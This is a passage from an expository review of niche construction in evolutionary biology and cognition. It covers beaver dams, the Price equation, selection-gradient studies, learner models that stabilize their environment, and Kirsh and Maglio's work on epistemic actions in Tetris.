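Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman count every change organisms make to the world as niche construction, including the layer of warm, moist air around a mammal and the chemicals a corpse releases into the soil. The sceptics argue that a definition this wide is inconsistent with the claim that biologists have hardly studied niche construction. Laland defends the definition, arguing that small by-products can have large consequences. Seabird droppings, for instance, have turned shrubland on islands into lush grassland.

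*How Individualized Niches Arise* (Trappes, Nematipour and colleagues, 2022) proposes a narrower definition of niche construction. Like Krüger and colleagues, it separates niche construction from niche choice and niche conformance, so moving to a better place no longer counts as construction. The individual must also play an active part in altering its environment, and the change must affect both its fitness and how well it matches its surroundings. A beaver felling a tree to build a dam meets this definition, but a wild animal whose habitat a farmer ploughs up does not.

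They also centre their definitions on individuals, and object that the extended phenotype skips the steps between a gene and its effect on the environment, where individuals can differ. Some queens of the California harvester ant tolerate other queens when founding a colony and some kill them, so colonies may have several unrelated queens or only one. The three mechanisms often overlap, as when a bird chooses a tree and then builds a nest in it.

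In *Three Kinds of Niche Construction*, by contrast, Aaby and Ramsey also count changes that an organism makes to its own body as niche construction. They reason that a niche is a relationship between an organism's features and its surroundings, so altering either one alters the niche. This is consistent, but it gives growing thicker fur and digging a burrow the same name, and explaining why an organism does one rather than the other requires the narrower terms.

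### When the dam itself evolves

Besides the three ways individuals can improve their match with the environment (adapting, moving and rebuilding), Edelaar and colleagues list a fourth, natural selection, which favours the individuals that already match best. Each of the things individuals do can be fixed or can respond to circumstances. Edelaar and colleagues discuss grasshoppers, for example, that choose ground to suit the colour they already have. Dark ones tend to sit on dark ground and pale ones on pale ground, where predators find them harder to see. A biologist might wrongly conclude from this pattern that the ground had affected their colour as they grew.

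One way to decide whether niche construction is an evolutionary process is to treat the built structure, such as a beaver dam, as a trait and ask what determines it. If only the builder's genes matter, the structure evolves by natural selection like any other trait. It may then affect selection on the animal's other traits, but so can any environmental change, such as a drought. If animals instead adjust the structure to their circumstances and pass it on to their offspring, it can change between generations without selection, and niche construction would count as an evolutionary process itself.

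They show this with the *Price equation*, which splits the change in a trait's average value into two parts:

change in average *Z* = Cov(*w*, *Z*′) + E(*Z*′ − *Z*)

Here *Z* is a parent's value for the trait, *Z*′ is the average value among its offspring, and *w* is the parent's number of offspring relative to the population average. The first term, a covariance, is positive if parents with more offspring tend to have offspring with higher values. The second term is the average difference in value between offspring and their parents.

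Two imaginary valleys, each with dams averaging 1 metre high, show the difference:

- In the first valley, half the pairs build to 0.8 metres and half to 1.2 metres. Their young inherit the same building habits through their genes, and the pairs with taller dams leave three times as many young. The values of *w* are 0.5 and 1.5, so the first term is 0.1 and the second is 0.
- In the second valley, every pair leaves one new pair, which takes over the family dam and adds 0.1 metres to it in response to floods. The first term is 0 and the second is 0.1.

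In both valleys the next generation's dams average 1.1 metres, but only the first valley needed natural selection.

Edelaar and colleagues conclude that niche construction "both is and is not an evolutionary process", depending on the case. This supports Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman less than it seems to. In the second valley, building is an evolutionary process only for the dam. For the beavers' other traits, it is still just a cause of selection, as the sceptics say, and those traits were the main reason for calling niche construction an evolutionary process. The conclusion also requires counting an inherited dam as a trait that evolves, which a biologist who defines evolution as genetic change will not accept.

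### Is selection different in surroundings that organisms control?

If building biases selection, the bias should be measurable. In *Deconstructing niche construction*, Burghardt and Laland discuss Laland's predictions, made while his team was still collecting the data. Where organisms regulate their surroundings, selection should be weaker and vary less across years and locations. Where they build something new, selection should at first be unusually strong.

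Clark, Deffner and colleagues, including Laland and Odling-Smee, tested the first of these predictions in *Niche Construction Affects the Variability and Strength of Natural Selection* (2020). They gathered published *selection gradients* from wild populations, which measure how strongly a trait affects fitness when other measured traits stay the same. Their data on changes over time consisted of 1,045 gradients from 26 studies of 24 species. Two researchers who had not previously published on the topic classified the source of selection for each gradient without seeing the gradients, and agreed almost perfectly. They judged that 534 gradients came from sources that organisms did not control, 48 from sources that organisms had built or chosen, and 463 from a mixture. Because there were few purely constructed cases, the main analysis combined them with the mixed ones.

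Selection from these combined sources varied much less from year to year, and the 99% credible intervals (the ranges that very probably contain the true values) did not overlap. The result was similar whether organisms had made physical structures or only chosen where to live or what to eat. It also held when the team misclassified a random tenth of the data, a test they repeated 1,000 times. Selection from these sources was also weaker on average, but the two estimates partly overlapped. The evidence on differences between places was poor, because it came from only 257 gradients and the pattern reversed when the team used only studies that had measured both kinds of source.

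Even the result over time calls for caution. The 48 purely constructed gradients came from three studies, each of a different species. The classification also depended mostly on what the original researchers believed was causing selection, and they may have been wrong. Only eight gradients involved new kinds of construction, too few to test whether new kinds make selection stronger. Clark and colleagues call their analysis "provisional rather than definitive" and say it does not prove that niche construction biases evolution.

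The result also does not favour one account of the beaver over the other. A burrow that keeps the temperature steady should make selection weaker and steadier, but we would also expect such burrows on Dawkins's view, since selection would favour animals that dug them. The result does support the idea that rebuilding the surroundings can reduce the pressure to change the body, as may have happened with earthworms' kidneys. The pressure may also move elsewhere. Clark and colleagues point out that humans control their surroundings to an extraordinary degree and have still been under strong selection in recent times.

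### Fish that build walls of sand

A cichlid fish in Lake Tanganyika provides a more direct comparison, because only some members of one population can rebuild their surroundings. *Neolamprologus multifasciatus* lives in empty snail shells on the lake floor. On sandy patches, groups dig out shells and pile the sand around their territories, leaving craters that each hold a cluster of shells. Other patches are a continuous layer of shells with little sand, and the fish are too small to rearrange the shells.

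In *Habitat Differences in Resource Density and Distribution Affect Ecology and Life History*, Bose, Dunster and colleagues (2025) expected stronger sexual selection in the clusters, where walls should help dominant males monopolize shells and mates. They took genetic samples from 835 fish in a clustered patch and 466 in a continuous one, and matched the young to their parents. In the table, *P* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if patch type had no effect.

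| Measure | Sex | Clustered | Continuous | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in number of offspring | Female | 2.14 | 1.43 | 0.067 |
| | Male | 2.57 | 2.05 | 0.33 |
| Variation in number of mates | Female | 1.47 | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| | Male | 1.95 | 1.61 | 0.43 |
| Selection for larger bodies | Female | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.065 |
| | Male | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

None of the differences is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. All four measures of variation are higher in the clustered patch, so the study may have missed a real effect, but it did not show that the fish's building changes selection.

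Predators were also present more often over continuous shells (11.2% of the time) than over clusters (7.1%). Fish in the clusters matured at a larger size, and males there were larger for their age. The walls may not explain these differences, because continuous beds also have more shells and less sand regardless of what the fish do. The team also sampled the two patches that supplied the genetic data at different depths and four years apart.

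Bose and colleagues expected building to strengthen selection by making shells easier to monopolise, but this prediction failed. Clark and colleagues tested their own, opposite prediction that building would weaken selection by protecting animals from their surroundings. Both predictions are reasonable, so the expected effect of niche construction on the strength of selection depends on what the structure does.

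### Could building change heritability?

Fogarty and Wade argue that niche construction can also affect evolution by changing how traits respond to selection. Normally, a trait's response equals its *heritability*, the share of its variation that comes from inherited genetic differences, multiplied by how far the parents differ from the population average. If the parents are 2 centimetres longer than average and heritability is 0.5, their offspring should be 1 centimetre longer than average.

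In their model, one trait alters a resource and the resource affects a second trait, *z*:

*z* = *a* + *e* + Ψ(*S*₀ + μ*S*₁ + μ²*S*₂ + … + μⁿ*S*ₙ)

The first two terms are the individual's own genetic contribution and random influences. *S*₀ is the total building done by the individual's group in the present generation, *S*₁ the total from one generation earlier, and so on back through *n* generations. μ is the share of each generation's work that survives into the next, and Ψ is how strongly the resource affects the trait.

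A calculation using mostly the paper's illustrative values gives a sense of the size of the effect. In groups of five slightly related individuals, with μ at 0.85 and selection acting only on *z*, the average of *z* rises by 2.0 units per generation if the resource has no effect on the trait. If the resource raises the trait, with Ψ at 0.1, the increase is about 2.8 units when the work of two past generations still counts and about 3.0 when the work of twenty does. If the resource lowers the trait, with Ψ at −0.1, the increase falls to about 1.3 units when the work of two past generations counts.

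Definitions of heritability that normally agree also give different values in such models. One of them can exceed 1 because it includes the effects of an individual's genes on others as well as on itself. Offspring can then differ from the population's previous average by more than their parents did.

Fogarty and Wade's model uses no field data, and they say that biologists still have to find out how often such effects matter in real populations. They present the model as an answer to critics who see niche construction as neither new nor useful. But they built it by extending existing models of how one animal's genes affect another's traits, so the critics could equally cite it as proof that standard methods can handle the problem.

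### What a neutral reader can grant to each side

The sceptics can accept everything that beavers do and still keep their list of four evolutionary processes. Dam-building evolved by natural selection, and any effect of the pond on the beavers' other genes also has to work through selection or one of the other three. Laland concedes that biologists can study all of this with standard theory. In *Organism-Constructed Environments are Different*, he also acknowledges that his view of niche construction as an evolutionary process "remains contentious".

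Their opponents are right that the list doesn't include where selection comes from. Like Lewontin's first pair of equations, a model that treats the pond as a fixed background leaves out the feedback between beavers and pond. Aaby and Ramsey describe a moderate position, in which niche construction adds such feedback to explanations by natural selection and is not a rival process. A neutral reader can accept this position without deciding what "process" means.

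Dawkins's account is enough to explain why beavers build dams, because the dam benefits the builders' own genes. It explains much less about how beavers evolve once they live in ponds. The case for niche construction theory is strongest in principle on this second question, but it still has too little evidence. Scott-Phillips and colleagues support it with ecological changes and mathematical models, not with measurements of selection on beavers.

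## A model learner that can slow the changes around it

Clark and colleagues found that selection varied less from year to year where organisms controlled its source. An animal that stabilizes its surroundings may also benefit within its own lifetime, because it has less to relearn. In *Constructing stability*, Lee, Flack and Krakauer (2024) explore this idea with a mathematical model of a learner in a changing environment. The learner can do better by adjusting how long it remembers (skill improvement) or by making the environment change less often (environment reshaping).

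### An environment that flips between two states

Suppose an animal looks for food on its left or its right, and at any time one side is more likely to have it. In Lee and colleagues' main examples, the better side would have the food about 60% of the time. The sides swap with probability 1/τ_E at each time step, so τ_E is the average number of steps between swaps, and a larger τ_E means a slower environment.

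The model represents the true odds by a number *h*_E, which is +0.2 when the right side is better and −0.2 when the left side is. The probability of food on the right is then ½ + ½ tanh(*h*_E), where tanh is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The learner has its own number *h*, which stands for its beliefs in the same way. At each step it takes a noisy reading of *h*_E and blends it with what it already believed:

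new *h* = (1 − *w*) × reading + *w* × old *h*

The learner has no memory if *w* is 0 and never learns anything if *w* is 1. In between, its memory τ_m = −1/ln *w* is the number of steps a reading takes to lose about 63% of its influence. A *w* of 0.9 gives a memory of about 9.5 steps. The noise depends on τ_c, roughly the number of samples behind each reading.

Lee and colleagues measure how badly the learner's beliefs fit the true odds with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

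mismatch = Σ *p*_E log₂(*p*_E / *p*)

Here *p*_E is the true probability of finding food on a given side, *p* is the probability the learner gives it, and the sum covers both sides. The mismatch is measured in bits and is zero only when the learner has the odds exactly right. If the true odds are 60 to 40, a learner with no preference has a mismatch of 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5), or about 0.03 bits. A learner that favours the wrong side by 60 to 40 has a mismatch of about 0.12 bits, four times as much.

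The mismatch in bits determines how quickly a gambler who divides each stake according to the learner's beliefs will fall behind one who knows the true odds. At 0.12 bits, the first gambler falls behind by about 8% per round.

### Why a slower environment calls for a longer memory

If the learner's memory is short, its beliefs change sharply with every noisy reading. A longer memory makes them steadier, but the learner then takes longer to stop favouring the wrong side after each swap.

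Both costs are easy to estimate when the memory is much shorter than the time between swaps. The learner averages over roughly τ_m readings, so the mismatch due to noise is proportional to 1/τ_m. After a swap it needs roughly τ_m steps to catch up, and this happens once every τ_E steps on average, so the mismatch due to outdated beliefs is proportional to τ_m/τ_E. Adding the two gives

average mismatch ≈ *a*/τ_m + *c*τ_m/τ_E

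where *a* is larger for noisier senses and *c* is larger when it is worse to favour the wrong side. A slightly longer memory reduces the first term at a rate of *a*/τ_m² and increases the second at a rate of *c*/τ_E. The best memory is the one at which these rates are equal, which gives

τ_m = √(*a*τ_E/*c*)

The best memory therefore grows as the square root of τ_E. This table sets *a* and *c* to 1 and compares two environments, one four times slower than the other.

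| Memory τ_m | Mismatch when τ_E = 100 | Mismatch when τ_E = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 10 | **0.20** | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.25 | **0.10** |
| 40 | 0.43 | 0.13 |

In the slower environment the best memory is twice as long (20 steps instead of 10) and the lowest mismatch is half as large.

Lee and colleagues reach the same square root slightly differently. They assume that the penalty for each step of relearning grows in proportion to τ_m, and that the gain from averaging grows with the logarithm of τ_m. The main part of their trade-off is then *A*τ_m²/τ_E − *B* log τ_m, where *A* and *B* are constants. It is lowest when 2*A*τ_m/τ_E = *B*/τ_m, which again makes τ_m proportional to √τ_E. The exponent depends on these assumptions. If the penalty per step were fixed and the gain still logarithmic, the best memory would be proportional to τ_E itself. Their numerical solution of the full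 model is better evidence for the square root, because it does not use these simplifications and the best memory still followed the square root in slow environments.

Real animals can tune their memory in a similar way. Piet, El Hady and Brody (2018), in *Rats adopt the optimal timescale for evidence integration in a dynamic environment*, gave rats separate pulses of evidence about a state that could change. The rats discounted old evidence at the best rate, when that rate was calculated from both the noise in their senses and the statistics of the task. They adjusted their discounting rate when the experimenters changed how often the state switched. Earlier studies had found that people also discount old evidence, but not at the best rate.

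A memory of intermediate length is not always best, however. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Adaptive Systems in Varying Environments* (2025) analyses microorganisms that switch between two forms as conditions change. In that model, a shorter memory always helps the population keep up with its environment, so memory can be worth having only if the form it preserves is generally beneficial. In Lee and colleagues' model, memory is instead useful because it averages out noise.

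### Slowing or speeding the swaps

So far the learner has only watched its environment. Lee and colleagues then let it change how often the sides swap:

probability of a swap = (1/τ_E) × [1 + α*v*² / ((*h* − *h*_E)² + *v*²)]

The number α sets the direction and strength of the learner's effect on the swaps. A *stabilizer* (α < 0) slows them, a *destabilizer* (α > 0) speeds them up, and a passive learner (α = 0) does neither. The number *v* sets how closely the learner's beliefs must match the environment before the learner has much effect.

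In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the sides normally swap with probability 0.20 per step, *v* is 0.1, and the stabilizer has an α of −0.95. The stabilizer lowers the swap probability to 0.01 if its beliefs are exactly right, but only to 0.16 if it has no preference between the sides and to 0.19 if it favours the wrong side by the full amount. A destabilizer of the same strength, with exactly the right beliefs, raises the probability to 0.39.

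A stabilizer therefore has to learn which side is better before it can keep that side better, so reshaping depends on skill. Reshaping also changes which skill is best, because an environment that changes more slowly calls for a longer memory. The square-root rule still holds for stabilizers.

### What stabilizing costs

The published model charges the learner nothing for slowing the swaps. Lee, Flack and Krakauer (2023), in *Outsourcing Memory Through Niche Construction*, an earlier version of the work, added three costs to the mismatch:

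*D* = mismatch + μ*H* + χ*G* + β*C*

The weights μ, χ and β set how much each cost matters, and a lower total *D* is better.

- *H*, the complexity of memory, is log₂(1 + 1/τ_m). Despite its name, it falls as memory gets longer, because a learner with a short memory runs through more different states in a given time. It is 1 bit for a memory of one step and 0.14 bits for a memory of ten.
- *G*, the cost of stabilization, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the natural swap rate and the slowed one.
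- *C*, the cost of precise senses, is log₂ τ_c, so doubling the number of samples adds 1 bit.

To work out *G*, suppose the sides naturally swap with probability 0.10 per step and a stabilizer lowers this to 0.05. The probability of no swap rises from 0.90 to 0.95, so

*G* = 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 × log₂(0.90/0.95) = 0.100 − 0.070 ≈ 0.03 bits

Halving the rate again, to 0.025, brings the total to about 0.10 bits, and lowering the rate to 0.01 brings the total to about 0.21 bits. The number of bits needed to slow the swaps grows without limit as the rate approaches zero, so no learner that must supply them can stop the swaps completely.

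Very slight stabilization, on the other hand, is almost free. For small changes *G* grows with the square of the change in the swap rate, while the benefit grows in direct proportion to it. A population of passive learners should therefore evolve at least a little stabilization, provided the stabilizers keep the benefit to themselves. (The preprint's appendix approximates *G* by half the squared change, which gives only 0.00125 bits in the example above. That is far too low, but the argument needs only the square.)

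Some invented numbers show when more stabilization is worthwhile. Suppose that halving the swap rate from 0.10 to 0.05 lowers the mismatch from 0.020 to 0.014 bits and lengthens the best memory from 4 steps to 5.7, as the square-root rule would suggest. The longer memory reduces *H* by 0.087 bits. If the precision of the senses stays the same, *C* cancels out, and stabilizing wins when

0.006 + 0.087μ > 0.030χ

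If χ is 1, stabilizing loses when memory complexity carries no penalty (μ = 0) and wins once μ is a little over a quarter. So stabilizing does best when the penalty is small for slowing the environment and large for short, complex memories. The preprint is inconsistent on the second condition. According to the main text, a large μ protects stabilizers against destabilizers, but according to the caption of the matching figure, it favours destabilizers. The formula supports the main text, because stabilizers have longer memories and so incur a smaller complexity penalty.

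### Free riders

The published version drops this sum. Lee and colleagues instead ask whether a few learners of one type can invade a population of another type, judging learners only by their mismatch. Whether they can invade depends on who benefits from the slower environment.

Suppose all learners share the same environment, and a population of stabilizers has settled on the best memory length for it. A few passive learners then appear. They do nothing to slow the swaps, so the swaps become slightly more frequent and the best memory length becomes slightly shorter. If the newcomers have this shorter memory, they fit the environment better than the stabilizers and their numbers grow. The swaps then become even more frequent, which allows passive learners with even shorter memories to spread, until no stabilizers remain.

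This is a *free-rider problem*, in which individuals benefit from something without contributing to it, and it may disappear as a result. Complexity Science Hub's *Why Elephants Never Forget* (2024), an account of the research from Lee's institute, illustrates it with muskrats and fish that use the ponds beavers make. Free riders usually win because they avoid the burden of contributing, as they do in the preprint. The published model has no such burden, and free riders win only because their memory suits the new conditions while the stabilizers' memory has become too long. A stabilizer with the right memory could also invade.

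Conversely, a few stabilizers in a passive population slow the environment slightly, and they spread if they have the longer memory that a slower environment requires. In a shared environment, almost any type can invade almost any other, so none is permanently safe from invasion.

Stabilizers gain a lasting advantage only if they can monopolize the benefit, meaning that each one experiences the slower environment it has made and its competitors do not. Stronger stabilizers then always fit their surroundings better than weaker ones, so the population evolves towards slower and slower environments. Lee and colleagues suggest that animals could achieve this by leaving scent trails their competitors can't detect, hiding food stores or concealing what they know. Destabilizers, by contrast, can invade only if their competitors also have to live in the faster environment, because the competitors'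 memories are then too long for it.

Complete monopoly is an extreme condition, and many animals, like earthworms, probably keep only part of the benefit. Lee and colleagues' invasion argument does not cover these cases or include the joint inheritance that lets builders spread in the two-gene models.

### When many builders share a row of niches

In *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments*, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) simulated a population whose members could raise or lower the quality of the places they lived in. The result depended on how many places there were and on how selection worked.

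The places, or niches, form a row from south to north, and each is naturally slightly better than the one to its south. A better niche can hold more individuals. The quality of a niche is its natural quality plus whatever its inhabitants have added or removed, and half of the accumulated change disappears each generation. Every individual has four genes, which set the quality it prefers, how wide a range it tolerates, how fast its genes mutate and how much it changes its niche. Individuals that tolerate a wider range do less well in the conditions they prefer.

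With a single niche, the population died out in all ten runs. In half of them it had been improving the niche and in the other half degrading it. The changes built up faster than the population could adapt to them. More niches made extinction less common:

| Number of niches | Runs ending in extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 |
| 20 | 4 of 10 |
| 50 | 3 of 10 |
| 100 | 2 of 10 |

With several niches, a population can leave the one it has altered. Once nobody is adding to the change, only about 3% of it remains after five generations. This fast decay makes building less rewarding in other settings, but here it protects the population.

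These runs used *global selection*, in which all individuals compete to reproduce based on their average success in the niches they can survive in. The population soon crowded into a few neighbouring niches. If its members happened to raise the quality there, selection favoured a preference for higher quality, which let them move north and do the same again. In nine of the ten runs with 100 niches, the population ended up at one end of the row, four times in the north and five in the south. Populations that could not alter their niches stayed near the middle. In the remaining run, the population repeatedly made its niches uninhabitable, moved to neighbouring ones and came back when the old ones had recovered. It eventually died out because it could not adapt to a period of improvement.

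Under *local selection*, individuals compete separately within each niche. Individuals in the same niche changed it by more similar amounts than under global selection, with about a hundredth of the variance. They tended to improve northern niches and degrade southern ones, which made both the niches and the population more diverse.

In Lee and colleagues' model, a learner that stabilizes its environment has less to relearn. In Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's simulations, however, adaptation became more important when agents changed their niches. Populations that did so evolved wider tolerance under global selection and faster mutation under local selection. No individual controls the combined effect of these changes, so a niche's quality can shift even when each inhabitant changes it only slightly. The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues' learners directly control how often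 their environment changes, whereas agents in the simulations control only their own contributions.

### When the agent and the environment adapt at different speeds

A *desire path* is a path that people wear across a lawn because the paved route takes too long. In *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018) simulated how such paths form, using a single agent in a maze of 8 by 8 squares. The agent tries to reach a target while avoiding closed squares. It can see only whether its current square is open or closed, and it plans one move ahead.

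The agent keeps a running count of how often it has found each square open or closed. It needs only one visit to change its estimate if its starting counts are low, but many if they are high. The maze works the same way. Each visit adds one to a square's count for "open", so walking over a closed square makes it more likely to be open next time. For example, after four visits, a square that started with a count of 0 for "open" and 1 for "closed" will be open 80% of the time, compared with 20% if its "closed" count started at 16.

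Bruineberg and colleagues combined fast and slow learners with mazes that changed easily or hardly at all. After four attempts at reaching the target, the results were:

| | Maze that changes easily | Maze that hardly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | Learns the existing route, and opens a shortcut without using it | Learns the existing route |
| Slow learner | Wears a shortcut to the target | Finds no open route |

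The fast learner misses the shortcut because it decides after one visit that a square is closed and never goes back to check. The slow learner isn't yet convinced that the way is closed, so it keeps walking the direct line, and its walking opens the squares along it. The slow learner therefore ends up with the shorter route in the maze that changes easily.

Bruineberg and colleagues measured how well each agent fitted its maze by its *free energy*, which is roughly how surprising its observations are, given its beliefs and goals. Over 32 attempts, the fast learner in the rigid maze had the best fit, so reshaping wasn't the better option overall. The fast learner in the maze that changed easily was at a disadvantage because it kept altering the maze it was trying to learn. The slow learner in that maze fitted poorly at first but steadily improved.

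The agent's model of the maze does not include the changes its steps make. Bruineberg and colleagues left these out deliberately, because an agent that could predict them could plan a shortcut and then make it. The agent's desire paths are therefore by-products of walking, like much of what earthworms do to soil. They show that an agent can reshape its environment to its own advantage without aiming to.

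### Assumptions and tests

All three models leave out things that would matter to a real animal. Lee and colleagues' stabilizer can alter only how often the environment changes, not how much food there is. Their environment has two equally strong states, although they report that the square-root rule also holds with more states or unequal ones. In Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's model, building does not directly reduce a builder's fitness, and a gene fixes the builder's behavior regardless of the niche's condition. Bruineberg and colleagues' maze can respond to only one agent, whose preferences never change.

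The models also depend on assumptions about how fast each process runs. Champagnat, Fritsch and colleagues (2026) write in *Niche construction as an emerging phenomenon* that most models of niche construction let the environment change as fast as populations grow and shrink, and treat evolution as slower. In their own model, the environment changes slowly, over the time it takes rare types to die out or take over. In one example, two species each use up their own resource and supply the other's. Depending on where they start, they either coexist in repeating cycles or both die out, one quickly and the other much later. Lee and colleagues' invasion argument starts from populations that have already settled on the best memory, so it may not predict what happens when everything is changing at once.

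Lee and colleagues make a prediction that biologists could check across species. They assume that an animal lives through a typical number of environmental changes, so its lifespan is proportional to τ_E. From the known links between lifespan, body size and energy use, an animal with ten times the lifespan should use energy about 1,000 times as fast, while its mismatch should be about a third as large. Learning badly should therefore matter most to small, short-lived animals such as insects, which would also gain the most from steadier surroundings.

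The rat experiments support the theory's account of memory, but the rats could not influence how often the state changed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that experiments still need to test how organisms might use niche construction to alter the pace of change. Researchers could give rats a similar task with a lever that slows the changes but takes some effort to press. If the model is right, rats that use the lever should start to rely on older evidence. They should also use it less when a neighbour that never presses it gets the same benefit, though they might learn to do that for reasons the model doesn't include.

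## Tetris players and planning programs that rearrange their workspace

Unlike Piet and colleagues' rats, people playing the video game Tetris can change the evidence in front of them. They turn and move the shapes they are trying to recognise, and do so more often than the game seems to require. Some of these extra moves may be quicker or less tiring than working out the same thing in their heads.

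### Why players turn pieces too far

In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall one at a time into a space 10 squares wide and 30 high. The player can give a piece a quarter-turn, shift it one square left or right, or drop it to the bottom. Full rows disappear, and the game ends when incomplete rows pile up to the top. Pieces fall faster as the score rises. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, chose the game partly because of this time pressure. If people make apparently useless moves even when time is short, they probably make them in slower tasks too.

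Kirsh and Maglio recorded the timing of every keypress and the state of the game, but they do not say how many people they recorded. They also wrote a program, RoboTetris, that plays as a standard theory of thinking would suggest. It takes in the image, picks out the important features, chooses where the piece should land and only then works out the keypresses to put it there.

If people played like this, a piece with four orientations would need 0, 1, 2 or 3 turns equally often, which is 1.5 on average. Players averaged more turns than expected for each type of piece. They also started turning pieces early, mostly 400 to 600 milliseconds after a piece appeared, with a few turns in the first 100 milliseconds, before the whole piece was visible.

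Kirsh and Maglio doubt that players start turning a piece on a guess and then change their minds, because the key turns pieces in only one direction. A player who goes past the right orientation needs one to three more presses to get back, which takes 75 to 750 milliseconds. They argue that skilled players whose early guesses were often wrong would do better to wait.

They explain some of the turns as *epistemic actions*, physical actions whose main purpose is to improve the agent's thinking. An example is a novice chess player moving a piece just to see what could follow. Epistemic actions can reduce the memory or number of mental steps a problem requires, or the chance of a mistake. A *pragmatic action* brings the agent physically closer to its goal.

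One keypress can serve both purposes, so Kirsh and Maglio looked for moves that made no sense as pragmatic actions. They found one in how players turn half-hidden pieces. At medium speed a piece takes about half a second to come fully into view, and turning it can expose the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. When two half-hidden pieces look alike, a player who knows the starting columns can tell them apart if they appear in different columns, but not if they appear in the same one. Players turned the pieces that shared a column more often, and turned those that could be identified by column no more than pieces whose visible part was already unmistakable. They therefore made the extra turn mainly when it would help them identify the piece, although none of the players interviewed had noticed that pieces start in different columns.

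In the clearest case, which occurred before about 1% of drops, Tetris players moved the piece to the side wall and back, apparently to count the squares and check that it was above the right column. They did this mostly before long drops, when the column is hardest to judge by eye.

| Player's level | Average drop, in squares | Average drop after going to the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 13.18 | 19.04 |
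| Advanced | 13.69 | 19.33 |
| Expert | 15.65 | 20.05 |

In Kirsh's graph of a task, moving a piece to the wall and back leads to the starting point, so the moves look wasted. Kirsh and Maglio suggest that each point should also represent what the player knows. The player then ends at a different point, because the piece is in the same place but the player is more certain which column it is in.

Kirsh and Maglio have weaker evidence that players turn pieces on the screen to avoid turning them mentally. In a pilot study, three players judged whether two pieces were the same or mirror images, and took longer when the angle between the pieces was larger. Kirsh and Maglio estimate from this that a mental quarter-turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, compared with about 300 on the screen, including the time to select the key. This probably overstates the difference. Their graph for L-shaped pieces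 covers times from 600 to 1,300 milliseconds, which include recognising both pieces and pressing a button. Only the increase with angle measures mental turning, and it cannot be more than 700 milliseconds for a half-turn, or about 350 for a quarter-turn. By that measure, the keypress saves very little time. It may still save effort, because the player doesn't have to hold an image in mind while comparing it with the gaps below.

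### Backtracking that increases with practice

The 1994 records could not show whether players take more epistemic actions as they improve. In 1996, Maglio and Kirsh's *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* followed two beginners through about 20 hours of practice each. It compared only the slow parts of the games, because better players spend more time at high speed, which would have distorted the results.

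Both players became faster in the way people usually do with practice, with large gains at first and smaller ones later. For one of them, LA, the time between keypresses closely followed the curve

time = 488 × *N*^(−0.214) milliseconds

where *N* is the number of half-hours played. This gives 488 milliseconds in the first half-hour and about 224 in the 38th.

LA's play also became less direct. Maglio and Kirsh counted a turn as extra if it did not lie on the shortest path from the piece's starting position to its final one. LA made extra turns on 4% of pieces as a beginner, 5% at the intermediate stage and 7% as an expert. Under most theories of skill, extra turns should become rarer with practice, since experts should make fewer mistakes and see the solution sooner.

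Maglio and Kirsh considered two kinds of mistake that might explain the increase. Slips of the finger should affect all pieces about equally, but LA made extra turns much more often with some shapes than with others. LA might also have confused a piece with its mirror image, but extra turns were no more common when the mirror image would have fitted neatly and the actual piece would not.

The timing suggests that LA was still deciding. Normally, the shapes with the most extra turns reached their final orientation after about 1,120 milliseconds. When LA turned them too far, they first reached that orientation much earlier, after 676 milliseconds for one shape and 754 for a mirror-image pair. Maglio and Kirsh conclude that LA kept turning the piece to help decide where to put it.

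These times could also have another explanation. As LA's fingers became faster, pieces may have passed through the right orientation more often before LA had decided on it. The extra turns would then be a side effect of speed and would not help the decision. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by giving players the same positions with and without the chance to make extra turns, then comparing where they put the pieces. Maglio and Kirsh did not do this, and they present detailed results on extra turns only for LA.

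If their explanation is right, improving a skill can make reshaping more attractive. In the worked example, an agent had to choose between putting its resources into practice and putting them into redesign. LA's practice instead halved the time each keypress took, which also made every epistemic action quicker. The player's knowledge matters too, because turning a piece helps only someone who can recognise what the turn reveals. A skilled player's extra turns are therefore a brief form of task redesign that depends on skill, as stabilizing does in Lee and colleagues' model.

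### Are the extra turns worth the time?

In *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, Maglio, Wenger and Copeland (2003) tried to measure both the benefit of an epistemic action and the time it takes. Fifteen students watched a rapid sequence of five to seven falling pieces, each visible for a quarter of a second. They then saw a test piece above a small board and had to judge whether it would fit, either as it was or after one rotation. In some trials an earlier piece gave them a preview of the test piece, the board or both. In 100 further trials the sequence ended with an instruction to press a particular key, so the researchers could measure how long an unplanned keypress took.

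Students answered after 528 milliseconds on average with a preview and 673 without one. Maglio and colleagues also estimated mental *capacity* from the *hazard function*, the chance that someone who has not yet answered will do so in the next instant:

*h*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) / *S*(*t*)

Here *f*(*t*) describes how often answers come at time *t*, and *S*(*t*) is the probability of not having answered by then. If 10 of 100 people have not yet answered and 2 of them answer in the next moment, the hazard for that moment is 0.2, although only 2% of all answers fall in it. A higher hazard suggests that people are doing more mental work per unit of time, and previews raised it by about 38%.

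Maglio and colleagues estimated the extra time by doubling each student's keypress time, to allow for one extra turn and one correction, and expressed it as a percentage of the 4.4 seconds that a trial lasted. The percentage gain in capacity was larger than the percentage of extra time, and the advantage grew with a longer delay between preview and test.

This comparison favors epistemic action. The two percentages measure different things, and most of the 4.4 seconds was spent watching pieces fall, which makes two keypresses look quick. A preview saved 145 milliseconds, while two presses at LA's late pace would take about 450. If the key turned pieces in only one direction, as in the 1994 game, correcting an extra turn of a piece with four orientations would also take three presses. The students never made an extra turn themselves, so the experiment shows that seeing another view of a piece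 helps people, but not that they gain by producing it.

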